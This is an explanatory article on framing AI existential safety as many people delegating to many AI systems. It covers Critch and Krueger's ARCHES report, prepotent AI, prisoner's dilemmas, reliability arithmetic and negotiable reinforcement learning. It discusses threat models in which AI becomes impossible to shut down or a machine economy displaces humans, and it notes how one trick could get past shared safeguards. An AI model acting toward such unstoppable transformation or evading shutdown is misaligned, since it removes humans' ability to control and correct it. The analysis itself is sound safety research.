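# Many people delegating to many AI systems as a framing for AI existential safety research

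## What delegation from many people to many AI systems means

In multi/multi delegation, many people or institutions hand tasks to many AI systems at the same time. The term is used in research on existential safety, which aims to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. Andrew Critch and David Krueger adopted it in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) because most earlier work had dealt with one AI system serving one person. They thought the combined behaviour of many systems could also cause a catastrophe for which no single system was responsible.

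Critch earned a doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2013. By his own account, he then traded stocks for a year, spent 2015 to 2017 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, and worked full-time until 2021 at the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). He now runs a company and works at CHAI about one day a week. Krueger was at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, when the report came out. According to CIFAR's profile *David Krueger*, he later taught at Cambridge and was a research director at the UK AI Security Institute. He is now an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal. He also founded Evitable, which Common Dreams describes as a non-profit that educates the public about AI risks.

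### The 2020 report and the research before it

Critch and Krueger wrote ARCHES for AI researchers who already had some interest in extinction risk and wanted to know what technical problems it might raise. They knew of no technical research agenda that discussed the subject at length. ARCHES describes 29 research directions without ranking them, and it does not try to show that extinction is likely. Critch and Krueger focused on extinction rather than global catastrophes in general because extinction is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. They included directions that could have bad side effects because they thought the list would be very short otherwise, and they describe the harm each direction might do.

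Critch and Krueger review five technical agendas from 2014 to 2018 and judge that four of them do not directly address AI systems that serve several parties. These four include *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), on accidents in machine learning, and a 2018 agenda by Jan Leike and colleagues, on getting a system to act as its user intends. The fifth, a 2015 list of research priorities by Stuart Russell and colleagues, touches on the subject in a section on law and ethics.

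Critch and Krueger found it understandable to focus on one person delegating to one AI system. If AI wiped out humanity, people could fairly complain that it had not done what they wanted, and getting a system to do what even one person wants is still hard. But they called an exclusive focus on this case misleading, because they expected that soon after one-to-one delegation worked, incentives would increase the number of both users and systems.

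### The four kinds of delegation

Delegation here means that people hand responsibility for a task to one or more AI systems. Critch and Krueger preferred the word because it treats humans as the ones who act and are accountable, and their arguments then need no claim about what an AI system believes or desires. The person or institution on whose behalf a system acts is its principal, or stakeholder. The names of the four kinds give the number of principals first and the number of AI systems second. Scheduling shows how they differ:

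- Single/single: one woman has one AI assistant that runs her calendar. It has to work out what she wants and do it.
- Single/multi: she has separate systems for her calendar, her travel and her email. Each may do its own job properly and the travel system can still book a flight across a meeting that the email system has just accepted.
- Multi/single: she, her husband and their two children share one assistant. They want different things from the same Saturday, so "do what the user wants" no longer settles what the assistant should do.
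- Multi/multi: rival firms each have an assistant, and the assistants compete for the same hours in the same clients' calendars. Each firm may be delighted with its own assistant while the clients' calendars become unusable.

It can be hard to decide how many principals there are. A firm contains many people, yet the last example treats it as one principal. Critch and Krueger allow this when an institution is so united and organised that an AI system could model it as a single human, but they leave when and how to do so as an open research question. The question matters in practice because if the sales and engineering departments both want the director on Tuesday morning, the firm's assistant faces the same problem as in the family example. Unity can also break down over time. The creators of a powerful system might act as one while they build it, then discover that they disagree about its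 use.

Counting AI systems also takes some judgement. Critch and Krueger's rough test is operational separation, which means that each unit runs on its own physical or virtual hardware, with rich connections inside the unit and much narrower ones to other units. By that test, a thousand copies of one scheduling assistant that exchange only short messages are a thousand systems. Describing the fleet as a single agent would hide the work of dividing tasks among the copies and deciding how much freedom each should have.

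Critch and Krueger consider three human abilities essential to successful delegation, however many people and AI systems are involved. Comprehension is the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do. The woman with the calendar assistant has it if she can tell, before she goes on holiday, how the assistant will treat an urgent request from her boss. Instruction is the ability to convey to the system what it should do, whether through typed requests, code, recorded data or some other channel. Control is the ability to keep or regain hold of the situation when comprehension and instruction fail, for instance by shutting the system down or repairing it. The purpose of shutting a system down is to override all other instructions, though Critch and Krueger concede that it could be called an instruction itself.

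More parties make each ability harder to define. One firm may want to understand a rival's assistant, but the rival has a claim to privacy. Control requires someone with the right to shut the system down, and some systems have no such person. The internet, for example, has no owner, and nobody has an easy, legitimate way to switch it off.

### Alignment, safety and existential safety

People who work on AI risk often use "alignment", "safety" and "existential safety" to mean almost the same thing. Critch objected to this in a November 2020 post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of the subject. He defined the terms as follows.

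AI safety means getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size, from a self-driving car hitting a cyclist to a machine ending civilisation. AI existential safety is the extreme special case of preventing AI from posing risks at least comparable to human extinction in moral significance. This definition is slightly broader than the one in ARCHES, which covers only extinction.

AI alignment means getting a system to do what some person or institution wants. Critch distinguishes intent alignment, in which the system tries to do this, from impact alignment, in which it succeeds. An assistant that tries to book its user a flight to Sydney, Australia, but books one to Sydney, Nova Scotia, is intent aligned but not impact aligned. Critch credits the emphasis on intent to a 2018 post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

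Some people also use "alignment" more widely, to cover everything needed for AI to develop in line with broadly shared human values. Critch thinks this goal deserves a name, but suggests calling it "humanitarian AI governance" instead. His reasons are that AI researchers had already settled on the narrow meaning of "alignment", and that the wider goal was already a concern of AI governance, the work of identifying and enforcing norms for AI and its developers.

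He argues that using a term to mean "preventing extinction" without saying so will confuse newcomers who take it at face value. His more important point is that alignment is a relation between a system and whoever it serves, while existential safety is a property of the world that all the systems and all their principals produce together. So it is at least possible to have alignment without existential safety, though the definitions do not settle how likely that is in practice. Researchers who use one word for both will have trouble noticing when progress on alignment creates new dangers.

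### Prepotent AI

Discussions of extinction risk had usually begun from superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 1998 as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Critch and Krueger begin from a weaker property, prepotence. An AI system or technology is prepotent if its deployment would meet two conditions:

- It would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, with the agricultural and industrial revolutions included.
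- No group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if all of them suddenly agreed that they should. Merely changing the form it takes does not count as stopping it.

Critch's short version, on his own page for ARCHES, is AI that is globally transformative and impossible, or very difficult, to turn off.

They made the change for two reasons. First, a system does not need every ability in Bostrom's definition to be dangerous. A virus can kill a far more intelligent animal because it only has to copy itself faster than the immune system can respond. Similarly, an AI technology might become unstoppable through rapid self-replication alone, through skill at manipulating people, or by outdoing the world's scientists and engineers at research. Second, they thought Bostrom's arguments for why humans could not stop a superintelligence assumed something like a rational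 agent with goals, and they wanted to avoid that assumption where they could. When CHAI announced the report in May 2020, it described prepotence as more likely to arrive before superintelligence.

ARCHES defines an "AI system" as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether they cooperate, compete or have nothing to do with each other. A whole economy of machines could therefore be prepotent even if no single machine in it is.

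A prepotent AI system would not necessarily cause human extinction. Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system misaligned only if humanity could not survive its deployment, partly because alignment with all of humanity is so hard to define. But they argue that an unstoppable transformation of the Earth would probably be fatal unless someone had taken care to make it safe, because people need particular temperatures, air, water and food, which most possible states of the Earth do not supply.

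The condition about unanimous agreement makes the definition strict. If people could halt a process by acting together but never do because each waits for the others, the process is not prepotent, however much damage it does. Critch and Krueger mention but set aside a related possibility, in which humanity could prevent its own extinction at every step but never does. This omission is a real gap for anyone whose main worry is coordination.

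The terms "multipolar" and "unipolar" describe how power is distributed, which the four kinds of delegation do not specify. A multipolar world has several AI-enabled powers, such as states or companies, none of which dominates, while in a unipolar world one power dominates. A world with billions of users and millions of AI systems is still unipolar if one government or company can overrule all the rest.

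### Some game theory

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two rival firms' assistants book rooms in the same conference centre. Each assistant can reserve just the rooms its firm needs, or add spare rooms in case plans change. The invented numbers below show how well each firm does, and higher is better.

| | B books only what it needs | B also books spares |
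|---|---|---|
| A books only what it needs | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A also books spares | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by hoarding and 3 by holding back. If B hoards, A gets 1 by hoarding and 0 by holding back. So A does better by hoarding whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both hoard and get 1 each, when they could have gotten 3 each by holding back.

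This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two arrested robbers. Each robber gains by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stayed silent than if both confessed. In the general form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the payoff for defecting alone is the highest, followed by the payoffs for mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone, which here are 4, 3, 1 and 0. Neither assistant has malfunctioned, and each has done the best it could for its own firm.

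A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving A and B from 1 each to 3 each is a Pareto improvement, but moving them from 1 each to 4 for A and nothing for B is not, because B is worse off.

The argument for hoarding depends on the firms playing only once and being unable to make a binding agreement. A contract with penalties would change the payoffs. Repeated play can also help, because each side can reward or punish what the other did last time. In 1950, the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times, and the players did not always defect.

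The tragedy of the commons extends the problem to many parties and a shared resource. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), Garrett Hardin imagined herdsmen who graze their animals on a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. Econlib, an economics website, traces this explanation to the Oxford economist William Forster Lloyd, who asked in 1832 why cattle on common land were so "puny and stunted". Suppose there are ten herdsmen, and an extra animal earns its owner 1 but does 2 worth of damage to the pasture. The owner bears a tenth of the damage, 0.2, and comes out 0.8 ahead. If all ten add an animal, each gains 1 but loses ten times 0.2, and ends up 1 worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the land can carry some animals with little harm, so an empty pasture is not ideal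 either. The herdsmen need a limit that they can all rely on.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who make the decision. When one of the ten herdsmen adds an animal, the cost to the other nine is an externality. So is the cost to a local charity that finds every room in the conference centre taken. The charity is in a worse position than either firm, because the firms could agree to split the rooms between them and still shut it out. Critch and Krueger have a similar worry about AI systems that learn to coordinate with one another, and suggest that methods that allow a human to be one of the coordinating parties may be considerably safer than methods that don't.

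They also compare AI development to carbon emissions, which countries keep producing because each follows its own economic incentives. They use the term "AI pollution" for releases by separate research groups that are harmless individually but could accumulate until someone or something combines them into a dangerous whole. In a 2020 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Critch said the most likely source of existential risk was externalities of this general kind, arising from competition among many AI systems and their stakeholders.

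## The argument that aligning one system to one user is not enough

Critch and Krueger argue against relying on one-to-one alignment because users and systems will multiply, people may fail to coordinate, and a failure that nobody can reverse would probably be fatal. Critch later calculated how reliable each use of AI would have to be.

### The multiplicity thesis

Critch and Krueger call the first step of the argument the multiplicity thesis. They write that soon after methods exist for a single principal to delegate effectively to a single powerful AI system, there will probably be incentives for others to acquire a share of control, for the creators or other institutions to replicate the system's abilities, or for both. The thesis concerns incentives, so it could be true even if governments successfully resist them.

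The number of principals could grow because outsiders will want a share of control over such an important system, and because its creators may disagree about how to use it. The number of systems could also grow, since the creators can make money by selling copies, and rival research groups that see what the system can do will want to build their own.

The most capable models of 2026 offer only a partial test of this argument, because none of them was prepotent and developers still had only imperfect methods for making one model serve one user.

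Outsiders did seek control over Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The US Defense Department wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A federal judge ruled for Anthropic in August, but a senior Pentagon official insisted afterwards that the designation still stood, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*.

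A second dispute concerned who could use the models. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to cut off every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Two weeks later the government let the company release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). On the same day OpenAI, a rival developer, limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which is hostile to the administration, argues that the government now decides who may use such models and when.

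These events support the prediction that outsiders will seek control, but they complicate Critch and Krueger's view that outside interest is a step towards having many principals. In June 2026 the most powerful outsider used its influence to cut off all users, and then to allow access only to a list of approved institutions. A government that kept this kind of control over much stronger systems could create a unipolar world.

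The prediction that creators will fall out with each other has less support. Critch and Krueger reason that partners who were unsure of success, or who did not foresee how their system would work, may never have discussed what to do with it, and that the higher stakes could then divide them. They give no historical example, and neither of the 2026 disputes is one, because Anthropic acted as a single party in both.

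Critch listed four pressures on a company to sell a powerful and alignable technology rather than hoard it. Sales bring in money and information, hoarding looks antisocial, selling lets society learn that the technology exists and adjust to it, and political elites will be happier if technical elites share.

Anthropic's releases fit this fairly well. In April 2026 it gave about 150 organisations a preview of Mythos, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). The South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) attributes the limited access to the model being so good at finding security flaws in software. In June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and kept Mythos 5 restricted. Within days it described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

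However, Anthropic's customers bought access to a model that the company still ran, so a single order late on a Friday afternoon could cut them all off. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, access returned on 1 July through platforms that Anthropic controls. Selling access this way creates many users and running copies, but one company can still turn all the copies off.

Nobody can do that with open models, which anyone can download and run. The American framework for advanced AI does not cover them, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes the resulting uncertainty about advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Rivals had also replicated at least some of what Anthropic's models could do. Anthropic said that the ability that prompted the June order, finding simple flaws in a body of code, was widely available elsewhere, including from OpenAI's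 GPT-5.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and its comparison did not cover everything Mythos could do. The Center for American Progress names several other American and Chinese developers of frontier models, but puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead. Replication takes time, and a leader with a much stronger system might act alone before rivals catch up.

The thesis describes ordinary commercial AI well, but it is harder to extend to a system close to prepotence, because in 2026 both Anthropic and the government put the tightest restrictions on the model they considered most dangerous.

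### Would people coordinate in time?

Having many users and many systems is not in itself a disaster, so Critch and Krueger ask whether future people could manage them without technical preparation. They set out three views on this question.

On the optimistic view, people with powerful one-to-one assistants could agree by non-technical means either never to build prepotent AI or to keep it safe, so work on multi/multi delegation would not be urgently needed in advance. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which countries signed 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. They also cite the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards without a formal hierarchy, by "rough consensus and running code".

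On the pessimistic view, people would struggle to coordinate unless someone had prepared technical solutions. The example closest to multi/multi delegation is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which Critch and Krueger attribute to competing parties using automated trading systems. AI could let algorithms interact in far more areas of life than share trading. Critch and Krueger also cite World War I, in which generals had machine guns and mustard gas but had not worked out tactics suited to them.

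Critch and Krueger think that the spread of powerful one-to-one assistants might destabilise the world, and they compare it to a great speed-up in human thought. Suppose that in ten years half of all people could think a thousand times faster than today. Science and diplomacy might advance enormously. But if the parts of the economy that sped up most were also the most polluting, the environment could collapse quickly. A rapidly shifting balance of power could also tempt many groups to seize what they could.

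None of these examples is decisive. The Montreal Protocol shows that countries can agree to give up something harmful, but 14 years is a long time in AI. Anthropic went from a restricted preview to a mass release in about two months. The flash crash involved rival automated systems but came nowhere near threatening human survival. World War I was a catastrophe, but people had not delegated the decisions to machines.

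Critch and Krueger take a precautionary view instead of choosing between optimism and pessimism. They hold that pessimism is most useful when it leads people to prevent what they fear. They end by saying that it is wise to study the challenges of multi/multi delegation and possible solutions in technical detail before the world becomes unstable enough to need them, which they explicitly call a value judgement. Someone who expects coordination to succeed can still accept this as a precaution. But the judgement does not settle how much of the available effort should go into such preparation.

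Critch was more pessimistic in his own November 2020 post, where he called progress in alignment inadequate for existential safety and said this concern was about half of his reason for writing. He accepted that one-to-one alignment is a good first step towards understanding many-to-many interactions. But he complained that AI researchers had once treated raw capability as a first step in the same way, and had been slow to think about safety and ethics as a result.

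Critch (2020) wrote in the comments under *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* that giving everyone a faithful AI system is like "turning up the volume" on each person's agency. This does not automatically make society better able to survive, and may only hasten a destructive outcome. He wanted systems that also fit into the society around them, so that outsiders can see what they are doing and tell that it is beneficial and fair. Without this, he expected people to fight over the systems. He assigned the largest share of his probability of existential failure to problems other than systems being misaligned with their users or creators. He supported these views mostly with reasoning and invented scenarios, so they are best read as informed judgement.

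### Human fragility and disasters without a responsible developer

Failures of coordination are common, and people usually survive them. In their human fragility argument, Critch and Krueger argue that prepotent AI is different because most possible states of the Earth would be deadly to humans. Machines already operate under the ocean, in space and on Mars, where people would need other machines to keep them alive. A prepotent technology's changes to the Earth might be harmless at first but become fatal as they compound. Each particular way the planet could become uninhabitable is unlikely, but there are many, so the chance that at least one happens is much higher. Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrary prepotent system to an arbitrary planet, which would most likely be unfit for people.

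An obvious objection is that AI systems are not arbitrary, because developers build them for customers who need air and water. Critch and Krueger allow for this by limiting the argument to systems that nobody has made an effort to render safe. They do not claim to know how much coordinated effort would reduce the danger. They mention Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which implies that people should expect catastrophic failures if AI turns the world into one complex, tightly coupled system. They contrast it with research on organisations that have run hazardous systems for decades without incident. They also ask why anyone would risk building prepotent AI, when AI can be highly beneficial without being prepotent.

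Fragility matters more when there are many developers, because each may assume that making the whole safe is someone else's job. ARCHES therefore classifies deployments of an unsurvivable AI technology first by whether a single team was mainly responsible for developing it. If none was, the deployment is type 1a, uncoordinated development. If one was, the team may have failed to recognise that the technology was prepotent (type 1b) or misaligned (1c), or the technology may have been deployed without the team's permission (1d) or with it (1e).

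Critch and Krueger illustrate type 1a with two groups. Group A deploys an AI system that manages machine-learning development online and lacks one key cognitive ability. Around the same time, Group B publishes an algorithm that supplies this ability. Group A's system learns about the algorithm, uses it and becomes prepotent. Some people in both groups may have seen the danger, but each group had its own reasons to carry on. Preventing this would require trusted assessments of what publicly available algorithms and hardware could do together. Critch adds that under most legal systems a harm is easier to define and punish when there is a responsible party, so harms that arise between parties tend to get too little attention.

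Behind these five types are social conditions that make them more likely. Critch and Krueger describe four, without claiming that the list is complete:

- Unsafe development races (2a): competing teams take risks that society would consider irresponsible. Even a team that understands alignment may move resources from safety to capability in order to win.
- Economic displacement of humans (2b): automated corporations replace human institutions, eventually including those in mining, oil and forestry. If the corporations can sustain and expand an economy without people, humans have nothing left to bargain with. The machine economy could then be prepotent although nobody in particular had deployed it, which would make it a case of type 1a. Critch later turned this idea into the story of the Production Web.
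- Human enfeeblement (2c): people become weaker in mind or body because machines do their work, and then mismanage dangerous technologies that earlier generations left them. Critch and Krueger suggest tracking literacy, numeracy, attention span and similar measures so that society would notice a decline.
- Impaired discussion of existential safety (2d): false alarms, party politics, secrecy or an association with science fiction stop people from assessing the risk together. ARCHES offers no technical research for this problem and leaves it to social scientists.

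Better one-to-one alignment would directly reduce type 1c risks, and it could make races less dangerous by making safety easier to achieve. Whether it would prevent displacement or enfeeblement is less clear, because both could in principle continue even if every system did what its user asked.

### A million operations

Critch's calculation concerns events that will happen very often. His examples are a person delegating a task to an AI system, a system making an important decision, a company deploying a system in a new setting, a system building or upgrading another, two systems interacting, and an hour passing in which AI has more control over the Earth than humans do. He imagines each happening at least a million times, which he calls a modest number. It is less modest for the hours of AI control, because a million hours is about 114 years. But a million delegations is tiny, since 100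 million people each delegating one task a day would reach that number in under 15 minutes.

Now suppose that some outcome, such as human extinction, must never result from any of these operations. Let p be the chance that one operation is safe, and assume that the operations are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another no more or less likely. The chance that all of them are safe is then p multiplied by itself a million times. Critch asks how large p must be for this chance to reach just 55%. With N for the number of operations and ln for the natural logarithm:

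p^N = 0.55, where N = 1,000,000

N × ln p = ln 0.55 ≈ −0.598

ln p ≈ −0.000000598

p ≈ 0.9999994, or 99.99994%

Each operation can therefore fail only about once in 1.7 million times. The operations need not be equally safe, since Critch's figure is an average on a logarithmic scale. But a single operation with a 50% chance of disaster would put the target out of reach, however safe the others were.

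A 55% chance of survival is also a low standard. In his comments, Critch wrote about getting existential risk below 3% or 1%. For a 99% chance that a million operations are all safe, each could fail only about once in 100 million times.

Such reliability would be very hard to confirm by testing. Critch asks how anyone could know that an operation is safe to perform a million times in a changing setting when it was safe the first thousand times in a controlled one. Even if the setting never changed, a thousand trials without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below about 0.3%. Showing that it was below one in 1.7 million would take about five million failure-free trials.

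Critch also gives a limit for harm that accumulates, such as pollution. He writes that to keep a million operations from causing 100 units of destruction, each may cause at most 0.00001 units on average. The correct limit is 100 divided by a million, or 0.0001, which is ten times looser but still very strict. The calculation does not require the operations to be independent, because a million harms with a given average have the same total whether they occur one at a time or all at once.

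The 99.99994% figure assumes that operations fail independently, which is doubtful. Copies of one AI model have the same flaws, so a trick that gets past one copy's safeguards will usually get past the others'. Suppose instead that the million operations fall into equal-sized, independent groups, and that the operations within a group are either all safe or all fail. The table shows how safe each group must be for a 55% chance that nothing fails.

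| Number of independent groups | Required chance that a group is safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 10 | 94.2% |
| 1,000 | 99.94% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99994% |

If ten unrelated models each carried out 100,000 operations, each model would need only a 94.2% chance of being safe throughout. Shared flaws therefore make the target much easier to reach, but they make any failure much larger. With a single group, there is a 45% chance that all million operations fail.

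Whether shared flaws are better or worse than independent ones depends on how much harm one failure does. If one failure is enough to cause extinction, as Critch's calculation assumes, others at the same time add no further harm, and shared flaws are safer because they leave fewer separate chances for disaster. If people can survive and repair isolated failures, shared flaws are more dangerous, because one flaw could cause a million failures at once, while independent failures at Critch's rate would average fewer than one per million operations. Failures in most delegated tasks seem survivable. Different models can also fail together if one system's mistake sets off another's, and the flash crash showed that automated systems with different owners can react to one another.

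Critch returned to this kind of arithmetic in a 2021 exchange with Christiano. He preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree and warned against treating a number very close to 1 as exactly 1, since 0.9999 to the millionth power is about 4 × 10^−44, while 1 to the millionth power is still 1.

The warning applies directly to a long chain of delegation in which each step preserves 99.99% of what the previous step passed on and nobody corrects the losses. But a degree of alignment is not a probability, and small errors do not always multiply. If a million decisions are each off by 0.0001, the errors typically add up to about 0.1 when their directions are random, because they mostly cancel, and to 100 when they are all in the same direction. Critch expected something closer to the second case, because competition pushes every company towards the same compromises. He also doubted that almost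 aligned systems would correct their remaining errors.

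## Serving several people with one system, and several systems at once

Researchers have proved exact results about AI systems that serve several principals and about systems that interact with one another, but mostly for idealised cases that only loosely resemble deployed AI.

### Two principals who disagree about the facts

Suppose a couple buys a household robot, or two countries consider building one powerful AI system together instead of racing to build two. The partners have to agree in advance on a policy, a rule for what the system will do after anything it might observe. They should at least want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no change to it would benefit one partner without hurting the other.

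The economist John Harsanyi gave the standard answer to what one system should maximise when it serves several people. His theorem uses utility, a number for how much someone values an outcome. As *The Sign Estimator* (2025) explains it, a group must maximise the sum of its members' utilities if it has consistent preferences, respects its members' indifference between prospects and treats them alike. If the group may favour some members, each person's utility gets a fixed weight. Two partners would then have their system maximise the expected value of w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are their utilities and w₁ and w₂ are the weights.

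Critch (2017) showed in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that fixed weights can fail when the partners hold different beliefs. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance that it will look green, while Bob believes the reverse. Neither cares about the colour.

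If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. But if it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, but no robot with fixed weights can carry it out. Whatever the colour, such a robot gives Bob everything if Alice's weight is below 1/3, halves the cake if her weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives Alice everything if it is above 2/3.

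Critch derived the rule that every Pareto-optimal policy must follow. After each observation, the system chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(observations so far) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations so far) × E₂[U₂]

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights the principals agreed on at the start. P₁ is the probability that principal 1's initial beliefs assigned to everything the system has since observed, given the system's actions. E₁[U₁] is the utility that principal 1 would now expect from the action. If both principals have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, so they cancel out and leave Harsanyi's fixed weights.

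The proof uses the fact that, judged at the start, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises w₁ times principal 1's expected utility plus w₂ times principal 2's. Each expectation sums over the histories that the system might observe, weighted by the probability that the principal gives each one. Once one history has happened, only its terms matter for the next action, and each principal's term is still multiplied by the probability that they gave that history. This shifts the weights, but the principals never renegotiate, because the shift was part of the policy they chose.

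Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights of 0.5. Ana gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.9, and Ben gives it 0.2. If it rains, Ana's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Ben's 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Dividing both by their total of 0.55 gives about 0.82 for Ana and 0.18 for Ben. If it stays dry, the same calculation gives Ana 0.11 and Ben 0.89.

Desai, Critch and Russell, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), built a small agent that follows the rule and ran it on a grid representing a frozen lake. The first principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move works. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that a move slips to a neighbouring square 20% of the time. On a lake where every move did work, the agent headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. The second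 principal had given such a run a probability of only 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. On a slippery lake, the agent's first move slipped. The first principal had thought this impossible, so that principal's weight fell permanently to zero.

### Is it fair to reward the better forecaster?

One argument for the rule is that both partners prefer it at the start. Ana and Ben each expect, by their own beliefs, to hold about 0.75 of the weight once tomorrow's weather is known. They cannot both be right, but neither has to give up anything they expected to keep. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) hoped that such gains would make shared systems, such as one office assistant for a whole team, attractive enough to replace separate ones. Critch's main motive was to give rival nations an alternative to an arms race.

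But one of the principals will be disappointed. Desai and colleagues simulated what the losing principal would expect at each step. The believer in slipping stayed optimistic until the agent turned away from goal 2, when this principal's expectations fell sharply. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a principal in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. The second reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS objected, in reviews published in 2018, that people often prefer a fair outcome to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else.

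The rule also lets a mistake about one subject reduce a person's influence over every other, so Ben's poor weather forecast reduces his influence over dinner. If he and Ana kept making the same forecasts and it rained ten days in a row, her weight would be about 3.4 million times his. This might be acceptable between two well-informed governments that knew what they were signing, but it would be harsh on citizens who have worse access to information and cannot withdraw.

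Critch does not present Pareto optimality as sufficient, and he points out that a policy of serving one player and ignoring the other is also Pareto-optimal. His theorem does not specify what the initial weights should be or guarantee that each player does at least as well as they would without a deal.

The partners may also lie about their beliefs. Critch listed the motive to do so among the unsolved problems, though the third NIPS reviewer thought the rule removed it, since a principal gains by supplying a model that predicts well. Critch's own cake example shows that the motive remains. Suppose the initial weights are equal and Alice falsely claims to think red and green equally likely. If the robot sees red, her weight rises to 0.83 and she gets the whole cake. If it sees green, her weight falls only to 0.36, still enough for half. The table shows what each of them expects given their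 true beliefs.

| | Bob is honest | Bob claims 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | Alice 27, Bob 27 | Alice 18, Bob 29 |
| Alice claims 50% | Alice 29, Bob 18 | Alice 20, Bob 20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and if both partners lie, they end up halving the cake again. Critch's theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the partners know each other's true beliefs and have already learned whatever they could from each other.

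Deployed language models are far from meeting these conditions. They do not contain a separate utility function and set of probabilities for each principal, and developers have no reliable way to obtain either from people. Instead, laboratories' written specifications for their models mostly rank the principals.

### Principals with a reason to mislead

Even partners who agree on all the facts may lie about what they want. An assistance game models one person and one robot. The robot tries to maximise the person's payoff but has to learn what that payoff is from the person's behaviour. Both have the same aim, so the person benefits from teaching honestly. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended the model to several people. The robot might then maximise the sum of their payoffs, or the payoff of whoever is worst off. But each person still cares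 about their own payoff, so honest teaching may no longer be the best strategy.

Suppose a robot imitates the average of what two people show it. One wants it to spend 20% of its time in the garden and shows it that. The other wants 60%. If she shows it 60%, it will spend 40% of its time there, but if she shows it 100%, it will spend the 60% she wants.

In a follow-up with the same main title (*Multi-Principal Assistance Games*), Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) studied a widely used family of methods that match averages in this way. They proved that a person can quickly calculate the misleading demonstration that benefits them most, so the calculation is not hard enough to prevent manipulation. Their real-world example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from conversation. In less than 24 hours, pranksters trained it to make racist comments, partly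 by feeding it extreme examples.

Two theorems by the philosopher Allan Gibbard limit what a cleverer method could do. A method is "straightforward" if every person has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. Gibbard's 1973 theorem implies that when demonstrations have little importance in themselves, a straightforward method without randomness must either restrict the robot to two possible outcomes or let one person decide the outcome. Allowing randomness helps only a little. His 1978 theorem implies that a straightforward method must then be a lottery among methods that have only two possible outcomes or leave the choice to one person. One such lottery is drawing a name from a hat and obeying that person.

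Fickinger and colleagues propose discouraging misleading demonstrations by making the people who give them lose some value. Suppose three people choose among three options by majority vote, with ties broken at random. One of them values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two have voted for her second and third choices. If she votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average. Voting for her second choice guarantees her 0.4, so she misrepresents her preference.

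Suppose instead that she votes by using an option herself, and that this matters as much to her as what the robot does later. Honesty is then worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 to her and misleading is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.80, so she is honest. If a person's three values add up to 1 and people can vote for an option without using it, a person can gain by misleading for a third of all possible sets of values. This share falls to a ninth when people have to use the option they vote for. If the demonstrations matter enough to people, the incentive to mislead disappears.

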